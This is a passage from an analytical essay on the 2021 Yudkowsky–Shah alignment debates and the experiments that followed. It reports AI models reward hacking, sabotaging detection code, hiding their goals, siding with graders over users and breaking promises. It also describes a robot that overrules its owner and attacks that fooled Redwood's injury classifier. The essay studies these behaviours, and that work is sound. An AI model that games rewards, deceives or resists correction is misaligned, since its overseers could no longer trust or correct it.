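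This record is decent evidence that the problem is hard. It is weaker evidence about the AIs that training will produce, because the attempts all concerned idealised agents that maximise expected utility, an average score weighted by probability. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in his log with Ngo, where he complained that people who see the failures decide to build an agent without explicit scores and assume that the problem has gone away. In his view, the mathematics describes whatever makes any agent effective, whether or not anyone wrote the scores down. Shah told him on 13 November that he didn't believe an AGI had to be coherent enough to rule out corrigibility, and that this was closer to the real source of his relative optimism. Shah offered to discuss it, but Yudkowsky replied to another part of the message, and they never fully debated the point.

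Soares also described a hope, which he associated with Christiano's side, that an AI might be corrigible at every step of its thinking, always doing what it predicts a person would want a corrigible AI to do. He granted that someone with enough mastery of minds could plausibly build this. But he expected ordinary training on many subjects to produce something else, because such training favours thinking that becomes organised around a goal.

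### An AI that is unsure what people want

Shah thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) provided a counterexample. In this framework, which Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley introduced in 2016, an AI tries to achieve a person's goal without knowing at the start what the goal is. It treats what the person says and does as evidence about the goal. This gives it reasons to ask useful questions, avoid irreversible steps, and prefer actions that look good under every plausible guess about what the person wants.

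Suppose a household robot has a plan that is worth 10 points to its owner if she likes the result and −10 if she doesn't. The robot can act at once or ask her first. She knows whether she would like the result, so if the robot asks, she allows a good plan and blocks a bad one. If the robot gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 on average and asking is worth 10*p*, so the gain from asking is 10(1 − *p*).

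| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting at once | Asking first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the delay from asking loses half a point, the robot asks when it is 90 per cent sure but not when it is 99 per cent sure. The result is worse if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she always blocks a bad plan but also blocks one good plan in twenty by mistake. If a robot that is 99 per cent sure asks anyway and she says no, it will still put the probability that the plan is good at about 83 per cent. Going ahead is then worth more than 6 points on average, so the robot overrules her for her own benefit.

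If the robot is right about what she wants, no harm is done. Yudkowsky was worried about a robot that is 99 per cent sure and wrong. The robot can infer her goal only by assuming something about how goals show up in behaviour, and he said nobody knew an assumption that would lead from observations to what people truly want. A weak system would pull a person back from the edge of a cliff, because almost any guess about human goals implies that it should. He compared this to people eating healthily in an environment where ice cream did not exist. But as the system gained more options, its best guess would differ from what people want.

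Yudkowsky concluded that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) had made no progress on corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction. He argued that an AI with a perfect starting assumption would do what people want and not need to accept correction, while an AI without one would stop accepting it once it was old and strong, when its mistakes matter most. Soares explained that corrigibility is meant to help a civilization survive failing to do the job right the first time. Ngo compared CIRL to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, which scouts to learn what will win and plays carefully until it has that information, but does not defer to anybody as a result.

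Shah had been using "corrigibility" to mean that an AI finds out what its user wants and helps with it. People at Russell's centre were used to treating Christiano's and MIRI's ideas of corrigibility as separate concepts. Yudkowsky, who had invented the concept and chosen its name from other people's suggestions, meant only the safeguard against mistakes that Soares had described. Shah then made a narrower claim, that CIRL shows an AI can be very good at pursuing goals and still spend its effort on learning what people want. Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo all agreed. Yudkowsky said he had written down much the same idea in 2001, and had kept looking for solutions because the idea was necessary but not sufficient.

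Shah then asked whether a person with enhanced intelligence could write a plan to help an alien civilization while leaving the aliens able to correct it. Soares conceded that he could write such a plan, but said he would not be motivated to. So the ability to produce powerful plans does not by itself rule out corrigible ones. Soares agreed that if someone had a powerful planner that only ever made corrigible plans, the problem would be mostly solved. "Aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit", he wrote. This makes the problem depend less on the mathematics of the off button and more on what training aims an AI at.

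### What training rewards

Soares also gave a reason to expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations when its alignment does not. He argued that certain patterns of thought, such as checking whether a step leads towards the goal, help in every subject. These patterns have simple mathematical descriptions, and training constantly reinforces them. In the MuZero example, the puzzles, games and robot tasks all reward them. The values people want the AI to have are not part of those tasks and have no simple boundary, and training bears on them much less directly, only through the ratings of replies.

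Shah replied that internet text, which the system has to learn to predict, contains a great deal about human values, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from values. On 13 November he expanded on this, arguing that an AGI would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, so human ratings would only have to connect its existing idea of helpfulness to its actions. He didn't think it would be shocking if gradient descent "hooks up those concepts in the right way". He would not have predicted this of GPT-3, because he thought it did not yet understand the relevant concepts.

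This reply narrows the gap considerably, because it means that the AI learns about values in bulk, much as it learns its abilities. But an AI that has read the internet also understands what pleases people, what fools them and what a rating is. Ratings could train it to act on any of these concepts, and in a weak-safe domain they would mostly lead to the same replies. The point about concepts therefore makes a good outcome plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. Shah was aware of this problem. When Soares asked him to describe the problem as MIRI saw it, he said that even training on exactly the right target might produce an AI whose goal matched the target only in training, and stopped matching when the AI built a nanosystem.

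Shah was not confident that the scenario was safe or that it was unsafe, and he kept asking why Yudkowsky was so confident. He usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that people would almost certainly die without a solution. On what he called an uncharitable reading, Yudkowsky and Soares had a "Murphy bias" and assumed the worst wherever they lacked an ironclad argument for safety.

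Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI to a rocket. He said a rocket can explode without any unusual mistake, because the strains and temperatures are high relative to what its materials can bear, and that design errors hardly ever make it come back with less damage than expected. The description fits rockets, but Shah wanted him to show that it also applies to AI, which depends on whether a slightly wrong goal would cause a disaster or only minor harm.

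### Shah's charge of circularity

On 13 November Shah asked again for a concrete account of how the scaled-up MuZero would go wrong. Yudkowsky said that a system like MuZero is dangerous from the start because it removes obstacles to its goal, whether they are Goombas or people. He said training might add patches that stop it from stomping on Goombas in one game, and the question was how those patches would fail when the obstacle was a person. Shah agreed, provided that the system had a misaligned goal, but he wanted to know what that goal was and how training on good replies had produced it.

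Yudkowsky could describe the AI's goal only in general terms, as something that correlated fairly well with high scores in the training environment. He thought that someone as intelligent as he was who knew only about genetic fitness, and had never seen an example, could hardly have guessed what a human would be like. He offered to make up "weird false specifics", but Shah didn't think they would change his mind about how hard alignment is.

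Yudkowsky and Shah then discussed a text-trained successor of GPT-3 that could do science. Yudkowsky argued that to predict what scientists write, a network must do something like science inside, and that people do science by setting themselves goals. They form a hypothesis, look for where it breaks and change it until it fits. Shah asked why human scientists don't take over the world in order to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky replied that the network might be predicting well for the sake of some other goal. Or it might have dozens of small goals that added up to good prediction in training but would combine into something quite different in a larger mind.

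The next day Shah objected that this kind of answer was circular. When he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, he was told about the deep patterns behind its abilities, and how they would lead it to kill people who stood in the way of a bad goal. He already accepted that a capable AI *could* cause a catastrophe. He wrote that "the main question" was why its abilities would be aimed at the wrong thing.

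He then listed four arguments that would not be circular, without endorsing them. The first was that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned. The second was that the feedback people give is probably wrong, and small errors could be fatal. The third was that even with perfect feedback, an AI with a bad goal might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. The fourth was that humans, the one known example of an intelligence that understands its own strategic situation, do not share the "goal" of evolution. He asked whether Yudkowsky was relying on these arguments or on some other claim about deep patterns.

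### The answer of February 2022

Yudkowsky had run out of energy, and the conversation stopped at that question for three months. On 21 February 2022 he wrote that he was unhappy for the series to end there, and he gave two kinds of reasons.

One example was evolution. Natural selection favored one thing in human ancestors, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives leave behind. It produced people who wanted food, sex, status and many other things that went along with fitness at the time. Humans later built Moon rockets without caring much about their genetic fitness. Their abilities worked far outside the ancestral environment, but their desires no longer matched genetic fitness nearly as well. Yudkowsky expected the same from gradient descent. He thought training on a precise measure would produce an AI whose goals happened to agree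 with that measure in the training environment and at the level of ability it had there.

The other reason was that human ratings contain systematic errors. People treat a loss differently from a gain of the same size, for example, so they may rate a treatment higher when they read that it saves 90 patients in 100 than when they read that 10 in 100 die. An AI that learned perfectly what produces the ratings would learn, correctly, that the wording affects them. More data would not help, because it would contain the same error. A stronger AI could get much higher ratings by manipulating the raters or taking physical control of the signal, and this would count as an improvement under the objective it had learned. Yudkowsky therefore argued that even an AI whose goal matched its training signal exactly would kill people.

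The two reasons form a dilemma. If training gives the AI only a rough match to the ratings, its goal will drift away from them in new situations, as human goals drifted away from fitness. If the match is exact, the AI copies the errors. Shah hoped for something in between, where the AI might learn the concept that the ratings were meant to express and treat the errors as errors. Training works against this to some extent. Suppose that raters wrongly prefer a confident falsehood in 3 comparisons out of 100. An AI that aims at the truth agrees with them 97 times, and one that aims at the ratings agrees all 100 times, so switching to the ratings would always improve the AI's score. How much this matters depends on how hard it is for training to tie the AI's goal to ratings compared with truth, and neither Shah nor Yudkowsky had any measurement of that.

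Shah had also suggested reducing the errors by having another AI help the human rater. Two copies of a network would argue for different answers, and a human judge would reward the one with the better case. The debates would start with mathematics and questions of fact, move on to questions like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with the steps of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do at the last stage, when the plan is to email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and each AI says that the other's plan is murderous. Shah answered that if the training had generalized perfectly, the debate could break the plan down into reasons that a person could follow. This assumes that the training would generalize, which was the point in dispute, as Shah more or less acknowledged later.

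The follow-up answers the charge of circularity, because neither reason assumes that the AI has a bad goal. But both reasons were already on Shah's list, and he had said that he understood them without necessarily agreeing. When Yudkowsky raised the example of evolution on 6 November, Shah had replied that it was something that could go wrong, "as opposed to something that almost certainly goes wrong". The follow-up did not show that it almost certainly would. Yudkowsky wrote that the goal-seeking part of a mind generalizes much further than its agreement with the training measure, but this restated the disputed claim, and his evidence for it came from one species.

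### How much evolution can tell us about training

Ngo found a weakness in the evolution comparison in the first session. He suggested that an AI with enough training might treat obedience as a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Ngo replied that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have given them the goal of maximising it, whereas an AI that has read about obedience does have a concept of obedience. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent works very differently from selection on genes, but he still held that strong training for one thing produces other things that correlate with it in the training context.

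Yudkowsky described the differences more fully in a later chat with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander asked why an AI couldn't learn morality as a child does. A child punished for stealing could learn only "don't get caught", but most children end up with a real aversion to stealing. Yudkowsky replied that children can do this because evolution gave them the parts for it. He compared it to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. The cold does not contain the instructions for growing fur, so another species in the same cold may not grow any.

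Yudkowsky also estimated how little room evolution had for such instructions. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, or about 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent of this is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, about 7.5 megabytes are left to specify 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to use simple tricks. People already predicted others by imagining themselves in their place, so a small extra circuit could make them feel some of what they imagined, and this helped them do favours and win allies. Gradient descent has no such limit on information and has a different history, and Yudkowsky concluded that no choice of training measure would make it produce a human.

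This is a good reply to Alexander, but it also makes evolution a worse guide to training. Evolution could encode only a few megabytes and relied on random copying errors that happened to help. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly, using examples of the behaviour that people want. If the two processes are too different for an AI to pick up morality as a child does, they may also be too different for an AI to lose its makers' goals in the way that humans departed from what evolution selected for. The two positions don't contradict each other, since Yudkowsky may need evolution only to show that selecting hard for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. Evolution does show this, but a single case can't support near-certainty that AI training will have the same result.

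Soares used the comparison again in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he called the danger the "sharp left turn". He expected that some AI would eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its greatest feats, much as humans had mastered rocketry. He thought its alignment would turn out to be shallow at the same time. The argument with Shah had not required the change to be sudden, but in Soares's version, methods that had looked successful for years could all fail at about the same time.

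The same summer, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky improved on Soares's point about what training rewards. He wrote that reality hits back when an AI has a false belief. An AI that overestimates the strength of a bridge, for example, will see the bridge fall. But an AI with the wrong goal gets no such correction as long as the goal leads to the right actions in training. This argument explains the asymmetry without appealing to evolution, and it is probably the strongest form of the claim that abilities generalize further than alignment. It leaves out the raters, though, who correct the AI whenever they catch it doing something bad, so the difficulty is confined to what they can't catch.

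In a 2023 essay against the sharp left turn, the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the comparison with human evolution. He argued that human abilities jumped because of a peculiarity in how evolution works. People learn a great deal in a lifetime, and for most of history nearly all of it died with them. Once culture could pass knowledge on, it accumulated much faster than evolution could respond. In AI training, the developers' process directly shapes what the network learns, and there is no comparable store of lost learning that could suddenly start to accumulate. Pope therefore argued that the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

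He made a related point about ice cream, a favourite example of evolution's failure. People learned to want ice cream only after they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. By the same logic, developers should avoid rewarding an AI for things they don't want it to do. Pope granted that this is not easy, since developers often use a learned measure of reward whose exact shape they don't know. That is a large concession, because Yudkowsky's argument about ratings is that developers will reward the wrong things without noticing. Pope's criticism therefore weakens the evolution comparison much more than the argument from errors.

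In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) expected new advances in capabilities to resemble past ones and not to break existing alignment techniques completely. He thought the problems they raised would mostly be "ordinary engineering challenges". Pope was extrapolating from systems that people could still supervise. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that people can no longer supervise, so he gives past success less weight than Pope does.

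### Does alignment generalize further?

By 2024 some researchers were arguing the opposite. Beren Millidge argued in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024) that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. A person can recognise a fair settlement without being able to negotiate one. People also write about their values constantly, so a network learns them as a by-product of learning to predict text, whereas acting competently over long periods in a messy world is much harder to learn. Millidge noted that children also pick up basic values years before they can do much with them. On this view, an AI should still understand what people want in situations where it can no longer act competently.

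Millidge's argument gives a better reason for Shah's point about concepts, and it is persuasive about knowledge. An AI that can design a nanomachine can surely tell that people would not want it to kill them. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values but doubted that training would make it act on them. Millidge compares judging with doing, while the dispute with Shah was about which judgement would guide the AI's actions. If developers can reliably connect an AI's own judgement of good and bad to its choices, then Millidge is right and the asymmetry favours them. If its choices are tied to the raters' approval instead, a better understanding of people makes the AI better at getting approval.

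Yudkowsky and Soares restated their side for a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" again relies on evolution, this time using the example of artificial sweeteners, which satisfy a taste that evolved for finding energy but provide almost none. This example is easier to follow than the one about Moon rockets, but it is open to the same objections from Ngo and Pope.

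In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that their critics had no standard argument for them to answer. Their more serious accusation, made in the title, is that the stories of doom are unfalsifiable. This has some force here, because both Yudkowsky and his opponents would expect an AI to behave well in every weak-safe domain, so good behaviour there cannot decide between them. One reader replied that Barnett and colleagues were wrong to insist on empirical evidence alone, but several steps of the argument can be tested. Researchers can put known errors into a set of ratings and check whether a model learns the errors or the intention behind the ratings. They can also train a model to behave well on one kind of task, give it a very different kind, and measure whether its skill or its good behaviour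 declines first.

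## What have experiments since 2021 shown about how trained behaviour carries over?

On 13 November 2021, Shah asked what goal a misaligned AI would have, and Yudkowsky said an experiment already under way might answer a small part of the question. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, was training a network to recognise violence in text written by a language model. Yudkowsky hoped the team could then change the text enough to find out what the network had learned "instead of 'nonviolence'", or at least a tenth of it.

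Yudkowsky had no such hopes for most experiments. In another discussion, a researcher suggested testing whether larger networks handle unfamiliar data better. Yudkowsky answered that the result would have no clear bearing on alignment, because an AGI would handle unfamiliar data well more or less by definition, and he expected its alignment to generalize less well. He thought that if Redwood's method worked, someone could try it on corrigibility and look for small versions of the failures he predicted.

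### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Redwood built, which counted only physical injury as violence. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second network, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury to a character, and the system discarded every sentence that scored above a threshold. The team used a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe, so they wanted a classifier that would almost never miss one.

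The classifier had 304 million adjustable numbers, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The team first trained it on about 166,000 excerpts, based on fan fiction and labelled by paid contractors. The contractors then wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased these into thousands more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After each round, the team retrained the classifier with the passages that had fooled it, a method called adversarial training. Shah had described a version of this method to Yudkowsky on 6 November as one way AI could help with alignment. In that version, an AI would search for the inputs that cause failures.

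The training made the classifier harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a passage that got through rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The training did not improve results on ordinary excerpts, where the original classifier and the final one each missed 2 injuries out of 2,447. They missed so few because the team had set the threshold below 0.2 per cent, which also made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. Human judges still found the remaining sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

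The passages that fooled the classifier give some idea of what it had learned. Two of them only imply an injury. In one that fooled the original version, a character who insists he is fine is told to look at his hand, and then that it is his only one. In one that fooled the final version, a woman who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. In September 2022 Ziegler, posting as dmz, reported that the classifier had also missed a much more obvious injury (*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz 2022). After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, shouting something about patrol vehicles. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10 per cent. Ziegler wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that Redwood's first announcement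 had been too positive.

Yudkowsky got part of what he had hoped for, because the classifier had learned something that matches injury in ordinary stories but not under attack. dmz also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot the style of the contractors' attacks. But the exploding eyes example is weak evidence about how an AI acquires a goal, because a small network may have failed to understand the sentence. Ziegler called such misses failures of capability, not of intent. In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the sentence when he asked it directly, but got it right when he had it go through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that it was unsurprising for a different model to get it right, since the sentence came from an attack on Redwood's own classifier.

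The result did not change the disagreement with Shah. He had already agreed that a network would not learn exactly the rule behind people's feedback, and said he had about five contrived examples of his own. He hoped for systems that understand human concepts better than GPT-3 did. Ziegler's practical lesson was to study failures that require skill. Hacking into a data centre is hard, so an AI that can do it can also refrain, and if it goes ahead, confusion is unlikely to be the reason.

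### Game-playing agents that kept their skills and lost the goal

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first well-known laboratory case of an agent's abilities carrying over to a new situation without the intended goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles competently. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

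Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind collected more cases the same year. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed that one too, although it was losing points.

These agents did what Yudkowsky had predicted, on a very small scale. This isn't evidence against Shah, who had never denied that it could happen and had helped to document it. Neither agent had read any text or had any idea what people wanted, so the results don't show whether an AI that understands people will aim at what they want. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. This remedy is more awkward for Shah, because nobody can do the equivalent in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the situations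 missing from training are the ones in which a mistake kills everyone.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models do have concepts of good and bad conduct, and researchers have found that narrow training can affect a model's conduct broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the examples did not mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, recommended dangerous drugs to bored users and said that AIs should enslave people.

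In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer-security class, and the broad effect disappeared. So the code alone did not cause the effect, and what the code implied about whoever wrote it probably mattered. Other groups soon got the same effect from bad medical advice and risky financial tips, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI traced it partly to a pattern of activity inside the network that also appears when the network processes the words of morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour mostly undid the damage.

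Neither side had forecast this result. It fits Yudkowsky's general warning that training on one thing produces other things, but not his picture of good behaviour as a set of patches that hold only where training applied them. A small amount of training in one subject consistently changed the model's behaviour in many others. If bad behaviour is linked in this way, good behaviour may be too, which is close to what Shah meant by training "hooking up" concepts that the AI already has. Yudkowsky wrote on X that he would not have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were getting tangled up with one another.

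The insecure code was artificial, since no company sets out to train on it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described an experiment closer to normal practice. It concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making the tests on a programming task report success without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, selecting tasks it could cheat on.

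The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hiding them. Nobody had trained it to sabotage code or hide its goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

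That last finding is the best laboratory example so far of the failure Yudkowsky described to Shah, in which training an AI not to stomp on Goombas in one game does not stop it from stomping on people. The researchers also found a simple remedy. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour never appeared. Apparently the model had been learning to act like the sort of AI that cheats against instructions, and the new wording removed that implication. The result also fits Shah's expectation that research could solve problems as they came up, although the researchers found this remedy because they could see the misbehaviour.

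### Siding with the grader

Yudkowsky's argument from errors in ratings was about an AI that aims at the ratings themselves. In ordinary use, such an AI looks just like one that aims at what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of scheming. They define "reward-seeking" as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

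They changed that belief to see whether the behaviour would change too. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, written as if a certain fact were true. One set, for example, said that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy uses the quotation marks that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

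The researchers needed two parties with opposite preferences because, when they described only one party's preference, the models generalized it to everyone. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. With two opposed parties, the method correctly identified which test models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership.

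They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tried a choice that matters. The model promises a supervisor to be honest and then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed this. To compare cases with different starting rates, Højmark and colleagues generally use the logarithm of the odds, where the odds of a rate *r* are *r*/(1 − *r*).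 On that scale, the published rates for broken promises come out as follows:

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the starting rate. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discuss honesty, so the difference between the two sets' rates is better evidence than either rate alone.

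Some checkpoints also reasoned about graders in writing. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader would reward an even one, and the model gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues chose their examples for clarity. In their tests of reward-seeking, the two checkpoints they examined reasoned explicitly about the grader in about 30 per cent of transcripts. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other people had trained to reward-hack. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

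This result bears more directly on the dispute than the others, and it favours Yudkowsky's second reason, the one about ratings. Where the reward process diverged from the developers' wishes, the late checkpoint mostly followed the reward process. The result fits his comparison with evolution less well, because humans never aimed at genetic fitness, whereas this model's behaviour tracked what scored it. Ngo had raised a similar objection to the comparison in the first session. But the measurement doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to serve some other goal, such as avoiding modification. If training produced the second kind, the comparison with evolution still stands.

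Shah can reply that these checkpoints had not yet been through the second stage of his example, training on human judgements of good replies, and that a fair test would measure the finished model. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the second stage would solve the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks in safety training too, even if it behaves well for the wrong reason. They also report that in earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, alignment training generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

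The finding may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to OpenAI's methods. One student project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking.

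### Which traits training selects

A simple argument about selection explains why the length and variety of training matter. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and each has its own trick that gets a high score. Training reinforces each trick on only one kind of task, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced on all 1,000. Even if the model starts out using this habit a hundredth as often as it uses each trick, the habit gets about ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick. With only ten kinds of task, the habit would get about a tenth as much reinforcement as any one trick.

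In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before such reasoning becomes dominant. The boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so greater variety can make up for even a very low starting probability. Van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, then introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking.

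Soares had used similar reasoning with Shah to explain why abilities would generalize. The newer work applies it to motives and gives numbers that an experiment could contradict. The reasoning doesn't necessarily support the pessimists, because if graders reward honesty on all 1,000 kinds of task, honesty also works across tasks. However, reward-seeking works wherever honesty does, and also when the grader makes a mistake.

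### Good behaviour that carried over

Developers have relied on good behaviour carrying over since at least 2022. That year, OpenAI's researchers found that a model trained on human ratings, almost entirely in English, also followed instructions in other languages. Shah would have expected this. Yudkowsky never denied that behaviour could carry over in this way, because a polite reply is no more dangerous in French than in English.

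In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues, also from Apollo and OpenAI, reported a harder test of whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what they had done. They taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting, then tested both on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, though some serious cases remained. The trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

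In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train good character more directly. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness, openness about the model's own reasoning, and corrigibility, and they found broad improvements on several alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish the scenarios, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, made their own and repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The training was brief, with 100 steps of 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 answers.

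The traits improved in subjects left out of the training, and the model did better on separate alignment tests. It was also harder to prompt into playing a harmful character. Good conduct had spread beyond the narrow training, as bad conduct had in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. But Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results from two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that their scenarios were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

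The inclusion of corrigibility matters because Yudkowsky considered it the property least likely to carry over. These results show that a model can learn to accept correction in one set of conversations and go on accepting it in others. They don't address his reason for doubt, which was that accepting correction conflicts with pursuing a goal effectively. Accepting correction interferes very little with a small model's task of answering questions. The conflict would appear in an AI with a long task that it could complete only by avoiding shutdown.

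A reward-seeking model could have produced the same scores, because a model that had learned to work out what a test of good character rewards would also do well on tests it had never seen. The harmful-character prompts only partly rule this out. Researchers could check by using the method of Højmark and colleagues to give a model trained this way the belief that the grader now rewards flattery while users and developers still want the truth. Shah's view suggests that a well-trained model would stay truthful, while Yudkowsky's suggests that it would follow the grader, at least if training had been long and varied. A clear result either way would distinguish the two views better than anything published so far.

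Even that experiment would use a model that people can supervise. All the models in these studies were too weak to take over if they misbehaved, and researchers could read what they wrote and retrain them. In the terms of the 2021 conversations, every test took place in or near a weak-safe domain. Researchers could test a little beyond this by persuading a model that nobody is grading it, or that nobody can switch it off, and watching what it does. But a model that falsely believes it is beyond human control still has only the abilities it had before, and Yudkowsky expected an AI's thinking to change as its abilities grew.

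## Will AI improve gradually enough to give warning?

Researchers can learn a lot about the next AI system by testing the current one if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, but if abilities jump, they may have tested only systems from before the jump. Christiano expected AI to transform the world in steps, with the first large effects coming years before the transformation was complete. Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly normal until an AI killed everyone. They debated this in September and November 2021, and Cotra and Shulman mostly took Christiano's side.

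### A worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that people usually learn to make a slightly worse version of something before they learn to make the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build it first. So before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, someone should have built one that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owners should already be making a great deal of money.

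In the dialogues, he split this into two claims: giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and many people work on a problem when solving it is worth a lot of money. He said both typically hold and was willing to bet on them.

His test was that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year, which gives the following rates:

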